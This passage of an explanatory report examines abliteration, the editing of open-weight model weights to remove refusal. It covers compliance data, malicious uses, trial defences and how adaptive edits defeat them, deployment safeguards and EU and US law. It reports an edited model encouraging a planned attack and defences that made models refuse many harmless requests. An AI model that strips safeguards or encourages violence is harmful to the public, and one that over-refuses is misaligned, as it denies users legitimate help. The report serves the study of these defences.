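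| Test | Modified models | Compliance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 20, various methods | 80.0% | 19.2%, five unmodified models |
| Lin and colleagues | 12, abliterated | 68.0% | 12.5%, the models they came from |
| Tech Against Terrorism | 2, safety training removed | 89% and 100% | No separate figure |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because each test used different prompts and defined compliance differently, but all three indicate a large loss of refusal. The results also suggest that NCITE exaggerates in describing abliterated models as having no guardrails. In Lin and colleagues' test, about a third of the abliterated models' answers still contained a refusal phrase.

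### From an answer to a harm

A compliant answer may be wrong, or it may repeat something that is easy to find. Tech Against Terrorism tried to account for this by running equivalent web searches and grading how much each answer added to the results. About a third of all answers gave help beyond what a search would provide. If every model gave the same number of answers, the two modified models supplied about 7% of the total, so most of the helpful answers must have come from models with their safety training intact. Removing refusal makes such help more reliably available, but people can often get it without an edited model.

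Hunter and Elson (2025), in *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, found that a constrained AI tool suppressed harmful ideas in response to a social threat. This suggests that safeguards can affect what people plan before anyone acts. But having an idea is different from carrying it out, so the result can't be used to estimate how much harm edited models cause.

Edited models might also influence people by encouraging them. NCITE (2026) demonstrated uncensored models to members of Congress in April 2026 and held a second event in September. There, a congressional staffer asked a model whether to go ahead with an attack that the model had just helped plan, and NCITE reports that the reply was yes. Hunter, who helps lead the project, told NPR that this kind of encouragement worries him more than the information itself. The published accounts don't describe the same conversation with an unedited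 copy, so they can't show whether the edit caused the encouragement.

### What people use them for

Lin and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence of actual use. They started with 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services and confirmed that 52 ran at least one uncensored open model. Of these, 37 offered "not safe for work" role-play, which is often sexual, and 8 offered storytelling of that kind. Another service was uncensored chat, offered by 15, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some offered more than one service. The team also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Twenty of them advertised applications, and in the rest experienced users advised others on building their own.

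These findings show that people have built services, some of them criminal, on uncensored models. They don't show how common such services are, because the researchers searched for applications that called themselves uncensored. Few of the findings can be tied to abliteration, since the models also included fine-tuned ones and ones that never had safeguards. The researchers' category of malicious services is broad, and includes sexual role-play between adults as well as material involving child sexual abuse.

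Reports about abliterated models in particular are mostly anecdotal. WXXI News mentions X users who said they had used such models to make pornography, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" model. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI provided operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths. Those totals do not separate edited models from ordinary chatbots, which people have also used to plan violence.

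Lin and colleagues found 229 open-source applications on GitHub that used uncensored models. Most had benign purposes, such as processing documents, voice assistance and medical advice. The researchers classed 14 as malicious: 11 for role-play, including one that imitated Hitler and produced racist text, and three for storytelling. Some developers may have chosen an uncensored model because of over-refusal, but the researchers did not ask them.

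Security professionals also see uses for these models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Hunter suggested that police might use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Both described possible uses rather than completed work. The tests for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court are more concrete, and NCITE's own demonstrations require such models to study.

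## Defence trials: training refusal to survive the edit

A developer cannot fix copies of a model that other people already have, so any protection in the weights has to be there at release. Ordinary refusal training offers little protection against editing because it only teaches the unedited model to refuse. Several research groups have therefore tried to train or alter models so that they keep refusing after someone removes the refusal direction.

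The developer gets one attempt to protect a model, while anyone with the weights can keep trying different edits indefinitely. The protection must be in place before the first release, because people can edit any public version that lacks it. The models in these experiments are already public without protection, so the experiments test methods but do not make those models safer.

### Longer refusals

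Chat models tend to refuse in the same few words, whatever the request. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that this uniformity makes refusal easy to remove because it keeps the refusal signal in the activations compact. They trained models to refuse at length, expecting the signal to spread over more tokens and more directions. Their reasoning fits the mathematical account in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, where uniform openings make the representation of refusal nearly one-dimensional.

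An extended refusal has three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and the ethical reasons for it. When asked how to fake the sender of an email, for example, the model explains what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques, and describes the harm they cause. The researchers had GPT-4o write such refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts and added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers to preserve the model's usefulness. They fine-tuned three models on this data, abliterated both the ordinary and the fine-tuned version of each, and tested them on 550 harmful questions.

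| Model | Refusal, ordinary version | Refusal, extended version | Coherent answers, extended version | MMLU, extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% to 20.7% | 100.0% to 92.7% | 100.0% to 89.1% | 46.4 to 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% to 15.1% | 100.0% to 90.9% | 100.0% to 98.7% | 65.0 to 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% to 13.6% | 100.0% to 96.7% | 100.0% to 96.2% | 59.6 to 54.4 |

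The edit lowered refusal by 78 to 80 points in the ordinary models and by at most 9.1 in the extended ones. However, it damaged the extended models more in other ways. The ordinary models stayed fully coherent and lost no more than 1.6 points on MMLU, while two of the extended models lost about 5. In the smallest extended model, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 26.7 to 49.5. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more intertwined with general ability.

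The incoherent answers also make the refusal rates less certain, because a judge may count a garbled answer as a refusal. If the judge did this for every incoherent answer from Llama 2, and both measures covered the same answers, only 81.8% would have been coherent refusals. That is still about four times the ordinary model's rate. A second judge, Llama Guard 3, gave similar refusal rates for the three edited models, between 89.3% and 94.6%.

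It is less clear that the length of the refusals protects these models. The researchers did not train comparison models on short refusals to the same prompts, so some of the benefit could come from the additional safety training. Longer refusals also make users read an explanation when a sentence might have been enough.

### Training on edited copies

A more direct approach is to make the edit part of training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces a version called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, the software computes refusal directions from the current model, uses one to edit a temporary copy, and measures how readily the copy produces harmful text. It then adjusts the original model's weights to make harmful text less likely from the next edited copy. A second part of the training objective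 trains the original model to keep producing safe refusals.

ART reduced the share of harmful requests answered after the edit from 93% to 49% in Gemma 3 1B, and from 99% to 65% in Llama 3.1 8B. The test was severe because it counted a request as answered if any of many edited copies answered it. A single copy might answer far fewer. ART also made Gemma refuse 11% of harmless instructions, none of which it had refused before.

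Earlier methods based on the same idea reported larger effects. Young cites a result for Llama 3 8B in which one of them, ReFAT, trained the model against ablation of the refusal direction and cut the attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. ReFAT has since done worse in other groups' tests. Another method ablated the direction at random during fine-tuning, so that the model learned to rebuild its refusal, and cut success by about 95%.

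### Misleading the estimate

Abliteration depends on an estimate of the refusal direction, usually a difference in means. A defender can try to corrupt this estimate without changing refusal itself. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) does this by changing a few units that contribute little in the model's feed-forward layers. Each unit responds to a pattern in the activation and writes along a direction. The changed units respond to the refusal direction by writing a strong decoy signal perpendicular to it. The signal grows roughly with the square of the refusal component, so it is much stronger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

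Suppose the refusal direction is the first axis, the harmless average is (0, 0, 0) and the harmful average is (3, 0, 0). A decoy that adds 30 along the second axis moves the harmful average to (3, 30, 0). The difference in means now has length √(9 + 900) ≈ 30.15, and its cosine with the refusal direction is 3/30.15, or about 0.1. If a later layer writes (3, 0, 0), ablating the estimated direction leaves (2.97, −0.30, 0), so almost all of the refusal signal remains.

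Muhamed and colleagues prove a general limit on this overlap, which shrinks as the decoy grows relative to the rest of the difference. But refusal can still be lost when the overlap is small. In the example, ablation removes all of (3, 30, 0) from the harmful average, including the 3 along the refusal direction, because the decoy is so large that even a slight overlap removes the refusal component. Refusal survives only if the model also writes it somewhere without the decoy, or can recover it some other way.

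Making the decoys perpendicular was not enough in the experiments. With random perpendicular decoys, Llama 3 8B still answered 72.3% of harmful requests after the edit, compared with 85.1% without a defence. With optimized decoys, it answered 1.8%. The optimization repeatedly simulates the edit and adjusts the decoys until the edit barely changes the model's output. Without this step, the model answered 43.2%. Because it simulates the edit, Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) resembles training on edited copies, but it adjusts only a few units and takes about two minutes on one data-centre processor.

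The researchers compared DDO with defences that fine-tune the whole model. Representation rerouting redirects the activations that lead to harmful answers, RepBend reshapes activations to separate safe from unsafe behaviour, and latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave safely when something disturbs its activations. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B answered harmful requests after the standard edit and after an automated search through many versions of the edit. The last column gives the share of alarming-sounding but harmless XSTest questions it answered before any edit.

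| Defence | Harmful requests answered, standard edit | Harmful requests answered, automated search | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| Representation rerouting | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

All five defences stopped the standard edit, but LAT and ReFAT hardly slowed the automated search and made the model refuse many harmless questions. RepBend did best on this model but worse on Mistral 7B, where the defended version answered 81.0% of harmful requests after the standard edit, close to the 86.3% for the undefended model. DDO kept the share of harmful requests answered at 8.0% or less in each of the six model families that Muhamed and colleagues tested, although they had to tune it separately for each model.

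A stronger version of DDO still allowed answers to as many as 65% of harmful requests under repeated attacks that adapted to the defence, and the best fine-tuned defence allowed 58%. DDO is intended to make the easiest edits harder, not to provide complete protection. It can also increase over-refusal, but ablating a separate direction for mistaken refusals raised the share of XSTest questions that the defended Llama answered from 91.6% to 99.2%.

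### Making harmful and harmless activations overlap

In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to remove the difference used to estimate the refusal direction. They train a model to produce similar activations for harmful and harmless prompts along the difference-in-means direction while still refusing the harmful ones. If the two groups overlap there, the direction carries little information about refusal, and removing it should have little effect. To keep refusing, the model has to represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in some other way.

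They measure how far each activation extends along the direction and then compute

separability = (difference between the two group means)² / (sum of the two group variances).

If the harmful prompts average 5 and the harmless ones 1, and each group has a variance of 1, separability is 16/2 = 8. Doubling every activation would multiply both the numerator and the denominator by 4, so the model can't lower separability just by shrinking its activations.

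At each training step, the software picks the prompts that are easiest to tell apart and adjusts the weights to make them harder to tell apart. The model could meet this objective by losing its ability to refuse, so the training also rewards it for reproducing the original model's refusals and helpful answers, and for refusing even when someone else has written a compliant opening to its reply.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the chance that a random harmful prompt lay further along the direction than a random harmless one fell from 99.7% to 48.8%, about a coin flip. A different linear direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but removing it did not stop the model from refusing. This other direction already separated the prompts at the first layer of the released model, before INSEP training, so Brugere and colleagues think it tracks the content of a request. This is another case in which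 harmful and harmless requests differ along a direction in a model's activations that does not control refusal.

Most tests estimated the direction from the same public prompt collections that INSEP used in training, which could have favoured the defence. In one check with a separate collection, the harm score (a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how far the model complied) was 0.033 with INSEP and 0.489 without it. A broader search for the direction raised the highest score with INSEP to 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues do not claim that INSEP would resist every other kind of edit.

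### Why a broken model must not count as safe

A classifier that looks for harmful content gives a good score to any answer without it, whether that answer is a refusal, a string of repeated words, an evasive question or a reply about something else. A model that produced only gibberish would therefore get a perfect score.

Brugere and colleagues found that several defences had low harm scores because of such failures. LAT lowered the harm score of Llama 3.2 1B to 0.003, but the model refused 86% of harmless requests. Gemma 2 2B defended with AMRA, which replaces refusal activations with random ones, scored 0.007 but gave a direct answer only 17% of the time. When asked how to write a controversial blog headline, a model trained with ART replied that it wasn't sure what "controversial" meant.

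To account for this, they combined several measurements into one score:

(1 − harm) × the lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of the original MMLU score retained.

Taking the lowest of the three middle values prevents fluent writing from making up for constant refusal. The Gemma model with AMRA can score no more than 0.993 × 0.17, or about 0.17, despite its almost perfect harm score.

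They used this score in the broadest comparison of abliteration defences so far, testing seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The attacks included four kinds of weight edit and one method that leaves the weights unchanged and starts the reply with a compliant opening. They trained each defence three times on every model to measure chance variation. Besides the defences already described, the comparison included Booster, which other researchers designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.

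| Defence | Average harm score | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 |

AMRA had the second-lowest harm score but also the lowest combined score, so judging by harm alone would have ranked one of the least usable defences second. ReFAT did worse than no defence on both measures. Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended model on at least one of the eight.

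INSEP's lead is large, but its inventors designed the comparison. They ran the other defences with their published settings, which may not have suited these models. When they searched for better settings on Qwen2.5 7B, representation rerouting improved from 0.459 to 0.763. INSEP still scored higher on that model, at 0.864 with its default settings, but the gap was much smaller than in the table. INSEP was also the only defence with a training term against supplied openings. With the supplied-openings test left out, it still ranked first on average and on seven of the eight models. The comparison included neither extended refusals nor DDO, so no published test ranks all four approaches.

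A model that works normally and becomes incoherent only after an edit is harder to judge, because the edited copy is of little use to anyone. Extended refusals may provide some of their protection this way. But the person editing the model can look for an edit that does less damage, so incoherence after one edit is weaker evidence of safety than a clear refusal. Brugere and colleagues therefore judged each defence against the strongest edit that left the model coherent.

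### Protection against one kind of change

Defences that resist one way of changing a model often fail against another. Kuo and colleagues tested this with two defences against harmful fine-tuning. TAR trains the model to keep refusing after simulated harmful fine-tuning, while SEAM arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins the model's general abilities. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered after each change.

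| Defence | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helped against the edit it had simulated but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, but the model still answered many harmful requests after either attack. TAR can also make a model less capable. In another of these experiments, it lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4% before anyone attacked it.

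The defences in Brugere and colleagues' comparison also gave little or no protection against harmful fine-tuning. After brief fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.727 without a defence and 0.717 with INSEP. Scores with the other six defences ranged from 0.705 to 0.790, and four were worse than with no defence. Fine-tuning takes more work than abliteration and requires harmful examples, so a defence that blocks only abliteration still removes the easiest way to remove refusal.

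Young's audit of five pairs of older and newer releases found that the newer models were not uniformly harder to edit. They should be if developers were building effective defences into their releases. After editing with a method that does not assume a refusal direction, the newer models kept between 26 points less and 34 points more refusal than their predecessors, although each figure comes from a single run.

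### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All these defences protect the model's refusals but leave its harmful knowledge in place. Kuo and colleagues conclude that truly robust safety for open-weight models will require removing that knowledge, which an edit cannot restore.

Young cites two studies that compare willingness with ability. In one, projecting out a single vector raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but the score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In the other, abliterated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

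Knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model, so a developer can instead try to filter the pre-training data to exclude documents about a dangerous subject, such as methods for making a pathogen more harmful. The finished model should then be unable to give a useful answer even if it does not refuse. Unlike a defence against a particular edit, filtering does not require the developer to guess how someone will try to remove refusal.

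Filtering has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so it can't repair an existing model without retraining it. It also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it, such as vaccine researchers. And it only helps against harms that require specialist knowledge, like biological weapons. Refusal still matters for requests that a model can meet with ordinary language and common facts, such as writing a threatening message or encouraging someone to carry out an attack.

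Pre-training choices can also affect refusal itself. Young mentions a study of a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the version pre-trained with a full set of safety measures resisted abliteration best. That result concerns refusal, so it does not show that the model lacked dangerous knowledge. Young also describes training a model to give mostly false answers to hazardous requests, on the assumption that someone will remove its refusal. Those answers could mislead legitimate users too.

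A user can supply dangerous knowledge that a model lacks by pasting a technical document into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine, and a capable model may be able to explain and apply what it reads. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model on the missing texts. Filtering should therefore help most when the information is hard to find and difficult to learn from a few documents.

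## Deployment and legal records: which safeguards remain once weights are edited

No training method tested so far keeps a model refusing after every kind of change to its weights. The remaining safeguards are in the software that runs a model or in rules about its use. Abliteration changes only the weights, so it can't switch off a separate filter or cancel a licence. But someone who downloads a model also chooses the software that runs it, and can leave out most of these safeguards without editing the model.

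| Safeguard | Who controls it | Effect of the weight edit | What the holder of a copy can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Whoever runs the model | Weakens it in some models | Leave it out or rewrite it |
| Output filter | Whoever runs the model | None, if the filter is a separate model | Leave it out |
| Internal-state detector | Whoever runs the model | May distort the signal it reads | Leave it out |
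| Usage monitoring | Whoever runs the model | None | Run the model offline, with no logs |
| Update or recall | The developer, but only on its own servers | None | Keep the old file |
| Licence | The developer, through the courts | None | Ignore it, at some legal risk |
| Platform rules | The site that hosts the files | None | Share the file elsewhere |
| Law | Legislators, regulators and courts | None | Break it, at the risk of a penalty |

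### The system prompt

A system prompt is text, so it protects an edited model only if the model still follows it. Arditi and colleagues tested this with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark that requires each model's default system prompt. They repeated the test without the prompt, because anyone with the weights can leave it out. The table shows the share of requests that the edited models answered.

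| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

In the edited Llama 2 7B, the prompt reduced the number of requests answered from 127 to 36. The unedited model answered none. The prompt made little difference in Qwen 7B, where compliance was 4.4 points (seven requests) higher with it.

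Arditi and colleagues concluded that the wording of the default system prompts probably doesn't fully account for the gap between Llama 2 and Qwen. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but the two families may also differ in how they respond to system prompts in general. The Llama result fits the finding of Wang, Miehling and colleagues that ablating a safety direction does little to stop a model from refusing when its instructions tell it to, so an edited Llama 2 may refuse because it is following its system prompt. Both families date from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to how a current model would behave.

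Even in Llama, where the system prompt has a strong effect, it protects people only when someone other than the user sets it. If a shop builds a customer-service assistant on an edited model, the shop keeps the system prompt on its server, where customers can't delete it. Someone running the model on a home computer writes the system prompt themselves and can leave out any safety instructions.

### Filters and detectors

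An output filter is usually a second model that reads each answer before the user sees it, and removing refusal from the first model doesn't change the filter. In Arditi and colleagues' ablation test on Llama 3 8B, the classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled 85% of the answers unsafe, so an operator using it as a filter would have blocked them. The other 15% probably included some harmless answers and may have included harmful ones that the classifier missed. Because all the prompts were harmful, the test doesn't measure how often such a filter would block ordinary conversations.

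A detector that reads the model's own activations, such as Latent Guard, is more vulnerable to the edit because the edit changes those activations. The harm signal may well remain, but an operator would have to recalibrate and test the detector on the edited copy.

Filters and detectors can protect the public from an edited model when a responsible operator runs it. The law firm Akerman similarly says that organizations running open-weight models on their own machines must rely more on their own governance than on the model's training for safety. It suggests they ask whether anyone could change the weights without permission and whether supplier contracts cover the risk of receiving an abliterated model.

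An organization can confirm that its copy of a model is the original release if the developer publishes a checksum. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single weight. The check is less useful for a quantized copy made by a third party, because quantization also changes the file and the developer may have no checksum for that copy.

### Monitoring, updates and recall

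A host can close an account whose requests look dangerous, but WXXI News points out that the developer of a downloaded model cannot monitor what users ask. This loss of oversight begins with the download, whether or not anyone edits the weights.

Nobody has to install an update either. Old copies matter less as people move to newer models, but people soon edit those too. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. By the end of that month, an American company was selling access to an edited version.

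### Licences and platform rules

A licence binds people who accept its terms, and those terms still apply after the weights are edited. To enforce a restrictive licence such as Llama's, the developer has to discover the breach, identify who is responsible and show that their conduct broke the terms. This is easier against a company that advertises an edited model than against a person using one at home.

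Many open-weight models come with no such restrictions. The software vendor Engenious notes in a blog post that permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT apply the same terms to a developer's release and an abliterated copy. These licences were written for software in general and let people modify and redistribute it, so they also permit removing refusal from a model.

European law gives developers a reason to choose permissive licences. Providers of open-source general-purpose models can be exempt from some documentation duties if they meet the conditions in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which include a licence that allows use, modification and distribution. A developer that banned modification to prevent abliteration would lose this exemption. The ban would also prohibit people from adapting the model to a new language or to medical notes.

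Platforms can act faster than courts because they can remove a file themselves. But terms on models modified for harmful purposes do not clearly cover abliteration, because removing refusal does not by itself give a model a harmful purpose. Hugging Face hosts thousands of edited models, which shows that it tolerates many of them.

Stricter enforcement could have a large immediate effect, since a few accounts supplied most of the downloads in Sokhansanj's survey, but the effect might not last. The developer of a popular program that automates the edit told NPR that he is working to keep it available if platforms take edited models down. Anyone who still has the original weights can repeat the edit with few resources. A takedown would mainly hinder people who can download an edited model but lack the skill or hardware to make one.

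### A company that sells access to edited models

Until 2026, someone who wanted to use an edited model usually had to run it themselves. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a Palo Alto start-up that edits open-weight models to suppress refusal, hosts them and sells access, so customers don't have to run the models. It launched its version of GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026. Customers can use the service through a web browser or an API, according to the security trade publication SC Media.

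The company presents the service as a tool for security work that other models refuse, including offensive cyber operations, red-teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) and tests of AI agents. A co-founder said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by modelling what attackers do. The company also seems to be courting developers annoyed by over-refusal. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology.

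A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and can't produce images or video. Removing the refusal direction suppresses refusal across many subjects at once, so the company probably blocks those two subjects in some other way, such as with a filter. SC Media reports that customers can turn on a moderation layer with their own rules. It also reports that the company is working on preventing violence but has no robust identity checks.

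The company claims on its website that the edit changes only refusal, and that reasoning, coding and performance as an agent "carry over unchanged". Researchers have measured side effects in other models, especially on long reasoning problems, which gives reason to doubt this. A customer who wants to rely on the service for security work would need a comparison of the edited model with the original GLM-5.3.

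Critics object both to the product and to the lack of rules around it. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, described a "nightmare scenario" in which a grey market develops for jailbroken versions of other companies' models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert cited by SC Media, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to do harm.

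In October the start-up launched a cheaper version. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, called the timing the worst possible. That week researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites, and developers were rushing to fix their sites before attackers reached them. A model that readily writes attack code could help developers check whether their repairs work, but it could also help attackers exploit unrepaired sites.

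### Why hosting restores a point of control

The start-up's customers never receive the weights, so the company has the same controls as any other host, including the system prompt, the filters and the power to withdraw the model. It can also ask customers for identification and end their access. Regulators and courts know whom to approach, whereas releasing the weights for download may leave thousands of unknown people with their own copies.

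But a business whose selling point is that its models don't refuse requests has an obvious reason not to restore much refusal, and moderation that customers configure themselves won't stop a customer who means harm. Goodfire, by contrast, filtered every customer's requests.

Hosting also gives more people access to edited models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another open-weight model released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Tech Against Terrorism regards this as a logistical barrier that disappears once someone with enough hardware offers a version with refusal removed as a service, perhaps from a country with permissive laws. For the largest models, hosting could let many people use an edited copy, but it also offers the best opportunity to supervise them.

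### European rules on modified models

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider. The provider is the person or organization that develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. Regulators take the answer from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025.

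The European Commission (2025) considers someone who modifies a model to be a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). Its indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

Abliteration takes far less computing than this threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens. The one-third threshold would then equal about 3.3 trillion tokens of further training. Finding a refusal direction only requires running the model, which takes about a third as much computing per token as training. Running it on a million tokens would therefore take as much computing as training on about 330,000, or one ten-millionth of the threshold. Editing the weights adds little to that.

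If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the developer used, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for original models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Abliteration uses far fewer operations than either threshold.

The threshold is only indicative, though. A regulator might call the edit significant however little computing it took, because removing refusal could considerably change a model's systemic risk even though it adds no knowledge. The Commission's FAQ makes this reading harder to defend, since it describes the one-third threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider and says modifiers will meet it only "in exceptional circumstances". The passages on modifiers don't discuss the removal of safeguards. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The Commission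 has said its approach may change as technology and the market develop.

Most modifiers who became providers would not have to restore refusal. Their duties cover only the modification, so they would have to document what they changed, summarize any new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. Abliteration needs hardly any data, so the last two duties would require little work. If the original model has systemic risk, a modifier who becomes a provider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version. Some hobbyists might be exempt from these duties, because the Act's definition of making a model available refers to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

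The original developer remains responsible for its own release. If the model has systemic risk, which the EU AI Act presumes for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the developer can't use the open-source exemption. It must test the model adversarially and reduce the risks it finds. It also can't argue that refusal training makes the model safe enough to be exempt from the systemic-risk category, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for exclusion. The Commission can therefore ask, before a release, what happens when someone removes the safeguards.

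It is unclear how strictly the European Commission will enforce these duties. It has been able to impose fines for breaches since 2 August 2026, but CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expected those to continue.

Websites that store model files have lighter duties under these rules. If a developer uploads a model to an online repository, the Commission treats the developer as the provider, not the repository. A company that builds an edited model into a service for customers in the EU may count as the provider of an AI system, with the duties the Act attaches to that kind of system, even if its edit was too small to make it the provider of a model.

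### Federal action in the United States

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The administration introduced the review framework in August. Open-source models have the safeguards that are easiest to remove, but Gizmodo reports that the framework exempts all of these models and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards.

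Congress has shown interest in edited models but has not settled on a response. After researchers demonstrated some to House members in April, Representative Andy Ogles said in a video that it was frightening how readily available they were. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had turned to narrower measures, such as limits on procurement, instead of a ban.

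The FRONTIER Act, a bill with one sponsor from each party, deals more directly with safeguards. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that it would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws at least as protective. A law requiring developers to install safeguards would not automatically apply to someone who later removes them from a copy, so its effect would depend heavily on whether it also covers people who modify or host models. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what any AI legislation will look like and that states may move faster.

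Export controls can stop a company from sending model weights abroad, but weights on a public website are already available abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is computing hardware, since the largest models need data centres. Congress and the Commerce Department are already tightening export rules on advanced chips, though they are concerned with China's access to computing power rather than with edited models.

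The other obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system regardless. A rule against publishing edited weights would probably face a challenge on these grounds. A rule about selling access to a running model might be easier to defend, because it regulates a commercial service and leaves people free to publish.

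### What to ask of developers and hosts

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers of powerful open-weight models to try removing their own safeguards before release and publish the results. The organization thinks a developer should restrict or cancel the release if the model is highly capable and its safeguards are easy to remove. It says it knows of no major open-weight release that has come with such a test.

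Publishing the results would be useful even without further action, because buyers and regulators could see how much protection a model's training provides. Testers could not rely on a single failed attempt to remove refusal, because Young found that repeating the same edit can leave quite different amounts of it. They would also have to grade the quality of the edited model's harmful answers.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* tested a range of open-weight models with a standard set of simulated attacks and found today's defences too weak to guarantee that a released model stays safe. If hardly any model can pass such a test, making release depend on passing would amount to a ban on capable open-weight models. The Waterloo team does not want a ban, and one of its members, Rambhatla, calls these models "essential to AI research and accountability".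 A more workable rule would consider both whether refusal can be removed and what the model can do without it, so that a weak model could fail the test and still be released.

Tech Against Terrorism also wants duties for platforms, repositories and companies that host models for others. Hosts could check large-scale users of models with refusal removed. These checks have a practical advantage over rules for developers, because a host can still act after a model is released. They would not reach people who run edited models on their own hardware, and a host could move to another country. But they would cover the largest models, which few people can run themselves, and would leave researchers free to download and study the weights.

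### The case for letting people modify models

Studies of refusal directions support the case for open modification. Arditi and colleagues could show how fragile refusal training is only because they could change the models they studied, and people who design defences need to attack their own work in the same way. If only a model's developer could run such tests, it would be the sole judge of its own safeguards.

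Security work gives a more immediate reason to remove refusal. A defender may need a working example of an attack to test whether a repair stops it, and a model that refuses to write one is of little help. SC Media reports that some security firms value edited models for advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. As another alternative to abliteration, developers of closed models could give vetted customers versions that refuse less, though a small firm or an independent researcher might not qualify.

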